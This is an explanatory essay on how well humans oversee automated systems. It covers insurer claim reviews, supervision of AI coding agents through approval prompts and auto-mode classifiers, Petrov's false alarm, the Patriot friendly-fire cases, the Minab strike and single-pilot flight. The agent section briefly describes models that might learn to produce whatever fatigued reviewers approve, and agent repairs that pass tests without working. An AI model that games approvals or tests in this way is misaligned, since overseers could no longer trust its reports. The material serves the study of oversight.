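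PxDx has no published override rate. ProPublica counted the claims that doctors denied but could not establish how many flagged claims the doctors approved.

Planting errors is a more direct way to test whether doctors read the files. Airports test baggage screeners this way, with software that inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags. At an insurer, the auditor could plant claims whose codes don't match but whose files plainly show that the patient needed the test. A doctor who reads the files would approve most of these claims for payment instead of denying them all by signing the whole batch.

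If a reviewer catches all of 60 planted errors, the auditor can be 95 percent confident that the reviewer misses no more than about 5 percent of similar errors. That estimate may not hold for real errors that are subtler than the planted ones. The auditor should also plant some correct outputs that look suspicious, to find reviewers who reject everything odd. Every planted case must be removed before it affects anyone.

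Review times are easier to collect, but they mainly help prove that a review failed. Nobody can read a medical file in 1.2 seconds, so a log full of such times shows that the doctors weren't reading the files. Times of five minutes may only mean that people left the window open. A record of which documents the reviewer opened is more informative and harder to dispute than an average review time.

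An agency can also give a random set of cases to a second group of reviewers and hide the program's answer from them. If the second group disagrees with the program in 15 percent of cases and the regular reviewers overrule it in 0.5 percent, the regular reviewers are probably deferring to it. Some of the difference could be ordinary disagreement between professionals, which the agency can estimate by giving the same cases to two people in the second group.

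Successful appeals are weaker evidence of the error rate. If 5 percent of patients appealed, as Cigna expected, 300,000 denials would lead to about 15,000 appeals, and the patients who appealed may have better cases or more patience than the rest. To measure its error rate, an insurer also has to review denials that patients didn't appeal.

### Checking a sample

An organisation that lacks the resources to review every output can still review some of them properly. Checking a random 1 percent of Cigna's 300,000 denials, at five minutes each, would take 250 hours, less than one doctor's working time over the two months. If 10 percent of the checked denials turned out to be wrong, the true rate would very likely be between 9 and 11 percent, which is far more informative than 300,000 signatures.

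The sample would not by itself help most of the patients, though. A 10 percent error rate means about 30,000 wrong denials, and the doctor would have found about 300 of them. Random samples also tend to miss rare faults. If a bug affected one claim in 10,000, it would hit 30 of the 300,000 patients, and the sample would have only about a one in four chance of including any of them.

Factories deal with the first problem by sending back a whole batch when the sample from it looks bad. An insurer could divide the denials into 60 batches of 5,000, check 60 claims from each, and send a batch for full review if any of those denials is wrong. The initial checks take 300 hours. A batch in which 5 percent of the denials are wrong would pass about one time in 22. But a batch in which only 1 percent are wrong would be sent for full review almost half the time, and each full review takes another 417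 hours. The method takes little time as long as the program is very accurate, and the insurer needs staff ready to do the full reviews when it isn't.

A reviewer can also concentrate on cases where mistakes are more likely or would do more harm, such as expensive treatments or unusual combinations of codes. This finds more errors per hour than checking a random sample, but it catches only the kinds of error that somebody has thought of, and it gives a misleading picture of the overall error rate. An organisation that has the time should do both.

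Whether sampling is acceptable depends on what happens to the people outside the sample. An insurer that discovers a fault in its list can pay the bills later, with interest. The Spanish police can't undo the harm if VioGén wrongly rates a woman as low risk and her former partner attacks her before anyone looks at the file. The law may also rule out relying on a sample alone. In Arizona an insurer can audit a sample of its denials, but a medical director must still review every one individually. Automatic approvals are different because these laws mostly restrict denials. Cigna says it pays 94 percent of PxDx claims without a doctor's involvement, and a small random sample would be enough to estimate how many of those payments are mistakes.

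## Programmers who approve the actions of AI agents

A programmer who supervises an AI agent seems better placed than Cigna's doctors were, because the programmer usually knows the software, can open any file, and wants the result to work. Oversight is still difficult because of how much the agent produces and what the programmer has to approve.

An AI agent is a program, built on a language model, that carries out a task in many steps and chooses the steps itself. A coding agent fixing a bug might read dozens of files, change several, run the tests, and try again if they fail. In January 2026 a typical work step of Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, took about 45 seconds, and only one in a thousand ran longer than about 45 minutes, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Some companies now leave agents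 running for hours. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives the example of Nuro, whose engineers run research agents overnight and review the finished changes in the morning.

### What the programmer sees

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a set-up in which Claude Code asks for approval before running a command or changing a file. This was the default until August 2026. The agent stops and shows an approval prompt with the proposed command or edit. The programmer can approve it, refuse it, or tell the program to stop asking about commands of that kind.

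Suppose the prompt shows the command "git reset --hard", which throws away any changes that the programmer has not yet committed to the project's history. The command is harmless if there are no such changes, but it can destroy a day's work if there are, and it looks the same in both cases. To answer well, the programmer has to remember or look up the state of the files. Most prompts need no such thought, because the command only lists files or runs a test. After enough of them, people stop paying close attention to what they are approving, which Anthropic calls approval fatigue.

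### How often programmers refuse

Anthropic reports that users approve 97 percent of permission prompts. Like a low override rate, this figure does not show whether people read what they approve, since most of the commands are probably safe. But users reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude presents for approval. A plan describes in ordinary language what the agent intends to do, so the programmer can compare it with what they wanted. Some of those rejections will reflect taste or a change of mind, so the 39 percent figure does not measure how often programmers catch errors.

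Anthropic also tested reviewers with planted errors. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in a practice environment. Partway through each session, the text of one approval prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, though nothing dangerous ran. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent among testers who met the command early in a session and about 5 percent among those who had already answered 50 or more prompts.

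Approval fatigue would produce such a decline, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people. Fatigue cannot be the main explanation for the approvals, because about five in six testers approved the command even when it came early. The testers were working on someone else's project and had nothing of their own at risk, so programmers guarding their own code might do better.

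Experienced programmers supervise AI agents differently from new users. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reproduces a study that Anthropic published in February. According to a summary on jc-aiwiki, people new to Claude Code let it act without approval prompts in about 20 percent of sessions, while those with at least 750 sessions did so in more than 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for people with about ten sessions. They seem to move from approving each step to watching the agent and stepping in. The higher interruption rate does not show that they catch more errors, because a person who has turned off approval prompts can stop the agent only by interrupting it.

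### How much time supervision takes

In Anthropic's study of its own workforce, *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report that by August the company's interactive agents were working six hours for every hour employees worked. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced.

Employees spend about 22 percent of their time managing agents, more than double the share a year earlier, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026), which relays an account in the Guardian. That is about 9 hours of a 40-hour week, compared with 20 hours of reading. The two figures cover different groups of staff, but the gap is wide, and some of the 9 hours must go to giving instructions. As with Cigna's denials, the hours available do not cover a proper review of every item.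 The load on engineers has grown too. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day into the company's software as in 2024, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

Programmers also face pressure to answer quickly. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, reports that 80 percent of the delays in Claude sessions come from agents waiting for a person. Idle agents are easy to see, but an error that a programmer misses may not show for weeks. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, points out that the workforce paper never discusses whether keeping the agents busy matters to the business.

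Researchers quoted in the Guardian questioned the motives and framing of the workforce report, which came out shortly before a possible stock-market listing. Anthropic sells these agents and uses them unusually heavily, so its figures probably don't describe an ordinary software company. But it has no obvious reason to exaggerate how little of the output its staff can read.

### Whether oversight wears out the overseer

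Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that the way companies design and deploy agents weakens human oversight. Agents generate more material than a person can follow and display it in a form that suits the agent's processing rather than the person's understanding. Long use then erodes the attention and skill that supervision needs, so that "oversight degrades the overseer." If developers train new models on the approvals of tired people, the models may learn to produce whatever people approve quickly.

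There is good evidence that the design of AI agents hinders oversight. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, found that people missed small but consequential errors when they checked an agent's long log of its actions. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers in the summer of 2025. Most never looked at the agent's reasoning while it worked. Afterwards, many judged the code by the agent's plan, by whether it passed its tests, or by skimming. One read every line because colleagues would rely on that developer to know exactly how the code worked.

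Mitchell and colleagues take these interviews as a sign that human control is weakening. Dhanorkar and colleagues call the shortcuts necessary adaptations to systems that are too fast and complex to follow in full. The interviews did not measure how many errors the developers missed, so they cannot show which view is right. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, which also employed the researchers, and the developers gave their agents small tasks, which made constant watching less necessary.

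The claim about eroding skill has weaker support. Much of the research Mitchell and colleagues cite is about people who use AI to do a task, such as writing an essay, rather than people who supervise it. The most relevant study, by Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), is about colonoscopies. Doctors working without AI found precancerous growths in 28.4 percent of examinations before their clinics introduced it and 22.4 percent afterwards. The study was observational, so something else at the clinics may explain part of the drop. Programmers may lose skill in the same way, and some of the 132 engineers and researchers Anthropic surveyed in 2025 worried that they would. But none of the evidence Mitchell and colleagues describe tracks programmers' ability to review code over months of working with agents.

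Several developers told Dhanorkar and colleagues that they found an agent's code hard to check because they had not written it. A programmer can have this difficulty without having lost any skill. Practising without AI would therefore not solve the problem, but having the agent make smaller changes might.

The training loop is a hypothesis, which Mitchell and colleagues call "potential". They base it on research showing that people prefer and trust chatbots that flatter them. The 97 percent figure makes it more plausible, because when people approve nearly everything, their approval is weak evidence that an action was good.

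They also answer the objection that programmers will adapt to agents as people adapted to search engines. A search engine, they argue, returns a page for the user to judge, whereas an agent carries out a plan of many steps, with actions the user has to authorise. They add that agents are improving too fast for users' habits to keep up. This may be true of step-by-step approval, but the rejected plans suggest that people still use their judgement when they can answer the question.

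Mitchell and colleagues want the makers of agents to save people's attention for decisions that need it. An agent could work freely within set limits, have software check whatever needs no judgement, and present related changes together. Before an important approval, the programmer might have to write down their own view or say what evidence would change their mind. Under their proposals, employers would provide breaks and rotation, have staff regularly do the work without AI, plant errors to see whether reviewers catch them, and make sure that reviewers do not benefit from approving actions.

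Making people judge first did not help them resist a failing AI in the heart-sound trial. Breaks and planted errors are more promising because, as Mitchell and colleagues note, they work even when the reviewer's judgement is already slipping. Mitchell and colleagues concede that measuring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance and that users may dislike tools that slow them down.

### Fewer approvals and harder limits

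Many engineers would rather ask people for approval less often. In The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing*, Eric Brandwine, a vice-president at Amazon Security, says that a human in the loop "isn't necessarily the gold standard". Hembree (2026), in *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing*, reports his argument that people who approve agents' actions over and over do a good job at first, then an acceptable one, and soon a poor one. Brandwine compares them to hospital staff who stop responding to alarms after too many false ones.

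At Amazon, each agent has its own identity and narrow permissions, and automated guardrails limit what it does. A log records every action and the person on whose behalf the agent acted. That person is accountable for the outcome. Hembree points out that Amazon sells AI services and gains if customers can run agents without a person at every step.

Anthropic has made a similar change. Since 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans have started in "auto mode" unless the user had chosen otherwise, while large companies could still decide for themselves. A separate AI classifier reviews the agent's actions and blocks those that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. Auto mode does not allow the agent to send code or passwords to an outside destination, so a programmer who wants to do that must leave auto mode or run the command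 personally. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, the approval prompts return.

Anthropic gave the classifier the same 1,053 dangerous commands that the testers had seen. Its published totals imply this breakdown:

| Who blocked the command | Commands |
|---|---|
| Both the classifier and the tester | 137 |
| Only the classifier | 800 |
| Only the tester | 6 |
| Neither | 110 |

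The classifier stopped 89 percent. Requiring a tester's approval as well would have raised that to 89.6 percent, but it would have interrupted someone for every command. On this evidence, a person who answers routine prompts adds almost nothing to a good automated check.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety system had already flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3 percent contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users choose their own mode and may do riskier work in one than in the other.

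The gain also depends on how much work the agents do. The testers missed 86 percent of the dangerous commands and the classifier missed 11 percent, about an eighth as many. If agents ran eight times as many commands, with the same proportion of dangerous ones, the classifier would miss about as many as the testers did. Automated review of finished code misses a larger share of problems. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that an automated reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on Anthropic's claude.ai website. Catching a third is still a real improvement, because those bugs had passed whatever checks existed at the time.

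Like the engineers, Mitchell and colleagues already recommend automated checks and limits on what agents may do. But while Brandwine's scheme, as reported, makes a person accountable, Mitchell and colleagues also want employers to keep that person rested, practised and free to say no.

### What people still have to decide

Before the agent starts, somebody has to decide which files, accounts and systems it can reach and what it must never do. This requires knowledge of the organisation as much as of programming. A classifier can detect a command that deletes a database, but may not flag one that deletes an ordinary-looking spreadsheet containing the only copy of the payroll.

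Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), an analysis of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, found that people typically make most of the decisions about what to do and Claude makes most of those about how to do it. Osmani, in *Agentic Autonomy Levels*, describes a shift from inspecting code to relying on evidence that the agent supplies, such as passing tests and screenshots. People must then judge whether that evidence is good enough, including whether the tests cover what could go wrong.

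Some actions still warrant careful human review. Anthropic advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems. In Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, an engineer named Kai runs three or four sessions at once and checks in when needed, but goes back to reviewing by hand when the work affects other teams. Human review also makes sense before a finished change is accepted into a shared project. In a 2026 test incident involving the UK AI Security Institute, a vigilant human maintainer stopped a harmful change.

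Brandwine's rule that the owner answers for the agent is fair only if the owner has these powers. An employee who cannot narrow an agent's permissions or read its logs lacks causal power and epistemic access, and would take the blame for someone else's decisions.

### Checking work beyond one's own ability

Three experienced programmers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed were checking work that their experience did not cover. One had released a feature written in Go, a programming language the developer had not known a month earlier, and said, "I reviewed every line and they looked legit." Another admitted to trusting the model when it used an unfamiliar software library. The third felt safer when two different agents gave similar answers, although two agents can make the same mistake.

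Mathematicians can avoid this problem by having a computer check proofs. Kagan-Kans (2026), in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution*, reports on a computer-checked AI proof that OpenAI released on 26 October 2026. The proof shows that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. That is half of a Millennium Prize problem, and the other half, the "mass gap", was still open in late November. A proof checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules of logic, and it is as reliable on the last step as on the first. Mathematicians can therefore rely on a proof that none of them could have found and that would take any of them a very long time to verify by hand.

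People have to judge whether a formal statement means what mathematicians think it means, because a proof checker can't. If a definition is subtly wrong, the checker will accept a flawless proof of something else. A committee of five outside experts accepted OpenAI's proof in November. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026), the committee also said that the earlier human work behind the proof had not received proper credit, a problem that proof checkers don't detect.

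Most of what agents do has no such checker because nobody has stated exactly what would count as correct. A request to make a shop's checkout page faster leaves out that prices must stay correct, customers' data must stay private, and another team must be able to maintain the code. Tests cover only the cases somebody thought to include, and Dhanorkar and colleagues cite research on agents' repairs that passed the tests but did not work. Programmers can prove mathematically that some programs meet a specification, but someone has to write the specification first, and a mistake in it carries through to the program.

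One of the developers interviewed thought that nobody would need to read the code if the tests captured exactly what the designer wanted. People would then have to review the tests and take full responsibility for them. They would have less to read, and an expert could review the tests without being able to write the program, but would need to know what the software is for and how it might fail.

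## Military operators facing a false alarm in 1983 and 2003

An officer who believes a false warning of attack may kill people within minutes, whereas a programmer who approves a bad command can often restore the lost files. The officer may also have only one machine's report to go on. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged such a report to be false. In 2003 crews of the US Army's Patriot air-defence system believed false warnings and shot down two friendly aircraft.

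### Petrov's five missiles

On the night of 26 September 1983, Petrov, a lieutenant colonel, was in charge of the command centre for Oko, a satellite system that watched American missile fields for launches. The US National Park Service notes that the Soviet military had shot down a Korean airliner three weeks earlier. Shortly after midnight a siren sounded and the system reported a missile launch from the United States, then four more.

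Petrov and his staff spent the first 15 seconds in shock, according to Peace Magazine's *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment*. The system had already sent an alert to general staff headquarters. Petrov correctly judged the alarm false less than five minutes after it began. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight reflected off high clouds for rocket flames.

He later said his main reason was the number of missiles. Physics Today reports that he expected an American attack to begin with a barrage big enough to cripple the Soviet Union, which five missiles could not do. He also distrusted the satellite system because it was fairly new and he knew it had flaws. His third reason was that ground-based radar, which he considered more reliable, showed nothing unusual.

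The lack of radar confirmation was weak evidence of a false alarm. A missile takes about half an hour to fly from the United States to the Soviet Union, and the radar could have detected it only some minutes after the satellites did. When Petrov decided, the radar screens would have been empty whether or not the attack was real.

His other two reasons show what his expertise contributed. Anyone on duty would have seen the same five launches, but Petrov could compare how likely they were in a real attack and in a malfunction. Suppose an officer expects a new system to raise one false alarm a year and puts the chance of an American attack that year at one in 100. An alarm is then 100 times as likely to be false as real. If false alarms usually involve only a few missiles, but only one real attack in 20 would start that small, the odds that an alarm showing five launches is false rise to about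 2,000 to one. These numbers are invented, but an officer who thought the satellites infallible or knew nothing about American war plans could not have reasoned this way.

Petrov's reasoning could still have been wrong, because the United States might have fired a few missiles first to kill the Soviet leadership, and such an attack would have looked much like what he saw. His expertise greatly improved his judgement, but he himself spoke of "a funny feeling in my gut", and Peace Magazine describes the judgement as largely a guess.

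### What one success can prove

Petrov is probably the best example of a lone technical expert who stopped a machine's error, but officers above him would still have had to decide whether to retaliate. Within minutes, they would have had the radar evidence he lacked.

Accounts also differ on what Petrov did and what his report could have triggered. According to NTI's *Russian systems show several missiles inbound from the United States*, he decided not to report the alarm to his superiors. Peace Magazine's account says they had already received the automatic alert. Sweeney (2022), in *Alert showed 5 US nukes inbound*, describes his job as alerting them for an immediate nuclear response. The arms control expert Jeffrey Lewis, quoted by WGBH (2017), says that under the protocols Petrov had learned, he should have reported the launches up the chain of command. Nobody knows whether his superiors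 would have launched or waited for the radar if he had confirmed the attack.

Even if Petrov's judgement did prevent a war, one success in one attempt is compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with a success rate as low as 5 percent. An officer who dismissed every alarm would have done just as well that night, but would have been useless in a real attack. Russia Matters' *In the Thick of It* quotes Petrov as saying in 2004 that foreigners exaggerated his heroism and that he had been "in the right place at the right moment".

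### How Patriot crews shot down two friendly aircraft

Patriot uses radar to track aircraft and missiles and fires interceptors at those it classifies as threats. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes its two modes. In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only if an operator authorises it. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, a system for destroying nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where there are many more aircraft to confuse with missiles.

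The Army at first told Patriot crews not to use automatic mode. That changed after the 1991 Gulf War, when Patriot appeared to do well against Iraqi Scud missiles. Scuds arrive too fast for a person to manage each step of the interception. By 2002, official guidance made automatic engagement the default.

Early on 23 March 2003, local time, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. It appeared to be heading straight for the battery's crew, who had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They sent the electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, got no reply, and fired, killing both men on board the Tornado.

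The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry, which found that the battery's crew had followed the rules. The inquiry listed many other contributing factors, including a fault in the Tornado's transponder that the aircrew did not know about. The battery could not try a second type of query because nobody had loaded the codes. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so it could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The software's definition of an anti-radiation missile covered types from all over the world, not just those Iraq might have had. The inquiry also concluded that if the battery's crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the plane as its flight path changed.

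After this, commanders wanted a second look before each shot. They left batteries in automatic mode with the launchers on standby, so the system could select a target but not fire. In April, radar interference created a false ballistic missile track. The tactical director, who supervised several batteries, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the director only wanted to prepare, but because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The interceptor searched for the missile with its own seeker, found a US Navy F/A-18 instead, and killed the pilot.

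A person started this attack by a positive action, as the campaign group Article 36 demands, but did not realise that the order would do so. An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not stopping the interceptor in flight. Hawley thought this unfair, because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. Ricks (2004), in *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet*, reports US Central Command's finding that operators at two batteries and a command centre had all mistaken the jet for a missile.

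### What the Army had taught its crews

US Patriot crews fired on nine Iraqi ballistic missiles and two friendly aircraft during the invasion, so 18 percent of their targets were friendly. Their readiness to fire led to the deaths of three airmen, but it also protected troops on the ground from the missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, counted eight of the nine missile engagements as successes and the other as a probable success, and none of the missiles did any damage.

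But coalition planes made about 41,000 flights, more than 4,000 for every missile that Patriot engaged. If each of about 60 Patriot units had one chance to misjudge each flight, there were roughly 2.5 million chances for error. At an error rate of one in a million, Patriot would shoot down two or three friendly planes. The board concluded that a largely automatic protocol, run by operators who had learned to trust the software, suited a heavy missile attack better than this war. It recommended giving operators more control.

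Unlike Petrov, the Patriot crews did not know that their system was unreliable, although the Army had the evidence. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, reports that operational tests had shown the system misclassifying aircraft. Training and procedures did not reflect these results. The Patriot units' culture emphasised "trusting the system without question", training consisted largely of rote drills, and the Army often put inexperienced people in key posts. Hawley had warned of such problems in a 1992 paper, and a member of the Army's investigating team later told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened.

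After the war the Army added incidents like these to the training and taught crews how to question the system's classifications. But by 2017 training was not much longer than before, and crews in tests still made similar mistakes in unfamiliar situations. Hawley considers an automated system with a poorly trained crew "a de facto fully automated system".

### The Navy's version of the same job

The US Navy's AEGIS system, which defends warships, can also fire without human input. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) compares how the Navy uses AEGIS with how the Army uses the similar Patriot system. On an AEGIS ship, several qualified sailors help identify each radar track, and they can do this by hand even when the system is in an autonomous mode. The crew can also switch on individual automatic functions, such as querying every aircraft in a certain area.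 Patriot's automatic mode gives operators few such chances to influence what the system does.

A 1991 Navy training manual also warned that friend-or-foe equipment might be malfunctioning, and told sailors to get as many aircraft as possible to check any contact that did not answer. This advice is very relevant to the loss of the Tornado, since the Army crew relied on a missing answer. But the manual added that if time was short, sailors must assume the contact was an enemy. With one minute left and no aircraft nearby, a Navy crew might have reached the same conclusion as the Army crew.

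A disaster also occurred under the Navy's approach in 1988, when the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, AEGIS had correctly identified a civilian aircraft that was climbing, but the crew reported a military one that was descending. The crew was fighting Iranian boats at the time, and an Iraqi jet had hit another American ship the year before.

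The comparison suggests that training affects which mistakes people make, since the Patriot crews accepted wrong information from their machine while the Vincennes crew misread correct information from theirs. It does not show which service is safer, because Kahn and colleagues give no error rates and a ship and a desert battery face different traffic.

### Maven and the school in Minab

In the 2026 war with Iran, the people checking the machine had to approve whole lists of targets. O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that US and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with the help of the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir. That is at least one every 86 seconds. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports that Maven combined radar signals, images and intercepted communications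 into one picture of the battlefield. It also identified the unit best placed to strike each target and proposed a plan of attack.

The 86 seconds are the average gap between targets, not the time available to check each one, since many people can review targets at once. If a careful check takes 30 minutes, 1,000 targets need 500 hours of work, which 21 review posts staffed around the clock could finish in a day. The military can also check fixed targets long before a war. But Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that operators get very little time to review the material and that mistakes will follow.

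On the first day of the war, a strike hit an elementary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab. O'Connor reports that it killed 156 civilians, including 120 children. The cause is still disputed, and as of 26 November the Pentagon had not released the findings of its inquiry.

Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, cites former military officials and others who blame human analysts. They say an old list identified the site as a Revolutionary Guard compound, and analysts missed the new walls and separate entrance visible in satellite images. The Decoder cites a Los Angeles Times report that an analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier, but the note went unseen and military computer systems did not share information. Other reports give AI a larger role. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) says a Pentagon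 investigation found that both outdated intelligence and AI-assisted targeting had contributed. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Maven recommended the site. According to Outlook India, Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault.

Several of these accounts could be true at once. Software that works as designed will still recommend a school as a target if its records list the building as a military compound. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that AI can amplify existing failures, even if it did not create the faulty intelligence. A reviewer who checked the target against the same records would have found no discrepancy. The useful evidence was in newer satellite images and online, where even Iranian business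 listings included the school.

### Time, evidence and the default

| Case | Time to decide | Evidence from outside the system | What happens if the operator does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petrov | Under 5 minutes | Knowledge of how a real attack would look | His superiors decide without his judgement |
| Tornado | About 1 minute | Almost none | Probably no shot, since the crew launched the missile |
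| F/A-18 | Very short | Enough to stop the interceptor, according to the Army board | The system fires once the launchers are ready |
| Minab | 24 to 48 hours for a last review, in normal practice | Recent images and public listings | The target stays on the list |

More time helps only if someone uses it to get new evidence. The Minab case allowed by far the longest review, at least on paper. Albergotti's sources say that reviewers who noticed an anomaly would normally have asked for a computer comparison of old and new images, but it is unclear whether anyone did. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado could have learned something just by waiting, but they believed a missile was coming at them and had no reason to expect the system to reclassify the target.

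An operator who knows the system's faults has a reason to look for other evidence, or to wait for it. Petrov probably differed from the Patriot crews more in this knowledge than in intelligence or courage. The Army could easily have given the crews the same knowledge, since its own tests had found the faults.

A system's default action matters most when its operator freezes or misunderstands the situation. Petrov recalled that all he had to do was reach for the phone, but he couldn't move and felt as if he were "sitting on a hot frying pan". His inaction alone would not launch a missile, whereas a Patriot in automatic mode with its launchers ready would have fired if its operator froze.

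A default to fire can still be the right choice in some settings. Suppose operators fail to act on one alarm in five. With nine real missiles and two false alarms, a default to hold fire would let through about two missiles on average, while a default to fire would cause 0.4 mistaken shots. Which is worse depends on what the missiles would hit. The 11 Patriot engagements also exclude any false alarms that crews rejected, so the true share of real alarms may have been lower than nine in 11. The case for holding fire is much clearer for a nuclear warning, because nearly every alarm is false and nobody can take back a retaliation.

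After the F/A-18 was lost, the Air Force stopped letting Patriot batteries fire without its specific permission, even in self-defence. The batteries shot down no more friendly aircraft in that war, but they didn't fire at anything else either. Hawley points out that a ballistic missile often arrives too quickly for a crew to get permission, and that the troops were lucky no more missiles came.

A target list could have a safer default with fewer drawbacks, at least for buildings, which don't move. If each strike required someone to first compare a recent image of the site with an older one, a missed check would delay the attack instead of letting it proceed. The military would probably hit fewer targets on the first day.

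## Whether one pilot can supervise an airliner

Petrov and the Patriot crews had minutes or less to judge a machine's report. An airline pilot may oversee an autopilot for hours before anything needs a decision, and a second pilot normally helps monitor it. Aircraft manufacturers have proposed leaving one pilot at the controls for part of a flight, and perhaps later for all of it. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) hired Dutch and German aerospace research centres to study whether this would be as safe as flying with two, and they finished in June 2025.

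### The two proposals

EU rules require two pilots on commercial flights in every jet, and in other aeroplanes with more than nine passenger seats. EASA considered two ways of relaxing this requirement. In extended minimum-crew operations (eMCO), two pilots are on board, but one rests during part of the cruise while the other flies alone. In single-pilot operations (SiPO), one pilot flies alone from take-off to landing.

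*Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) sets out the manufacturers' argument that cockpits are already so automated that one pilot can handle long stretches of cruise while the other sleeps. Many long-haul flights now carry extra pilots so that the crew can take turns resting, and this arrangement, called eMCO, could reduce their number. That saving would also require a change to the limits on pilots' working hours. Rutten and colleagues assumed that these limits would stay the same, so they expected no economic benefit.

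EASA's test was whether the new arrangement would be at least as safe overall as flying with two pilots. A manufacturer could make up for the missing pilot with better equipment or help from the ground. *Report on the preliminary safety risk identification for SiPOs* (Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck, 2025) lists seven design aims that Airbus presented in 2022, including dealing with a drowsy or incapacitated pilot, reducing workload and allowing a safe toilet break. But manufacturers did not tell the researchers how they would achieve these aims, so the researchers could not judge the planned cockpit.

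### How the researchers tested the idea

The researchers described how two pilots handle each part of a flight, from a routine radio call to a fuel leak. They then went through the same situations with one pilot and asked what would be missing. They also reviewed earlier research, interviewed people in the industry, analysed survey responses from 6,300 pilots, and ran two simulator experiments.

| | A320 simulator | A350 simulator |
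|---|---|---|
| Crews of two | 5 | 9 |
| Pilot left alone | Captain | Co-pilot |
| The other pilot | Slept in the cockpit seat | Waited outside, awake |
| What went wrong | Destination closed, then an engine caught fire | A passenger fell ill; in a second flight, two hydraulic systems failed |
| Main measurements | Sleep, fatigue, speed of response | Workload, awareness, decisions |

The A320 team wanted ten crews but found only five in ten months. The team offered no fee, the sessions began at 3 a.m., and the topic was politically sensitive among pilots. Neither experiment included crews who flew with both pilots on duty throughout, so neither could measure whether one pilot does worse than two, or by how much.

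### Incapacitation

A pilot who has a stroke or a heart attack may lose all control at once, but this is rare. Rutten, Roelen and colleagues (2024), in *Report on pilot incapacitation management*, put the risk of sudden and complete incapacitation at no more than about one in a million per hour for pilots aged 55 to 64. If pilots of that age flew alone for 100,000 stretches of two and a half hours, the chance of a single case would be at most roughly one in four.

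Subtle incapacitation, in which a pilot is still awake but slow or confused, seems to be far more common. Pilots in the survey noticed it in a colleague about twice per 1,000 flight hours. At that rate, the same 100,000 stretches would include about 500 cases. The figure is rough because the survey did not define the term, and many respondents probably counted severe tiredness. It also leaves out cases that the other pilot did not notice.

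A second pilot is fairly good at noticing when the other is incapacitated. In a 1971 simulation of subtle incapacitation, colleagues took between 30 seconds and 4 minutes to notice, and 90 seconds on average. A colleague can see that the pilot is sweating or making illogical inputs, and can ask what is wrong. In US accident data from the 1980s, the other pilot landed safely after all 51 recorded incapacitations on scheduled airlines. On charter and similar flights, 32 incapacitations led to 32 deaths, all on aircraft with one pilot. Accident records may miss charter pilots who fell ill and recovered, so the real difference is probably smaller.

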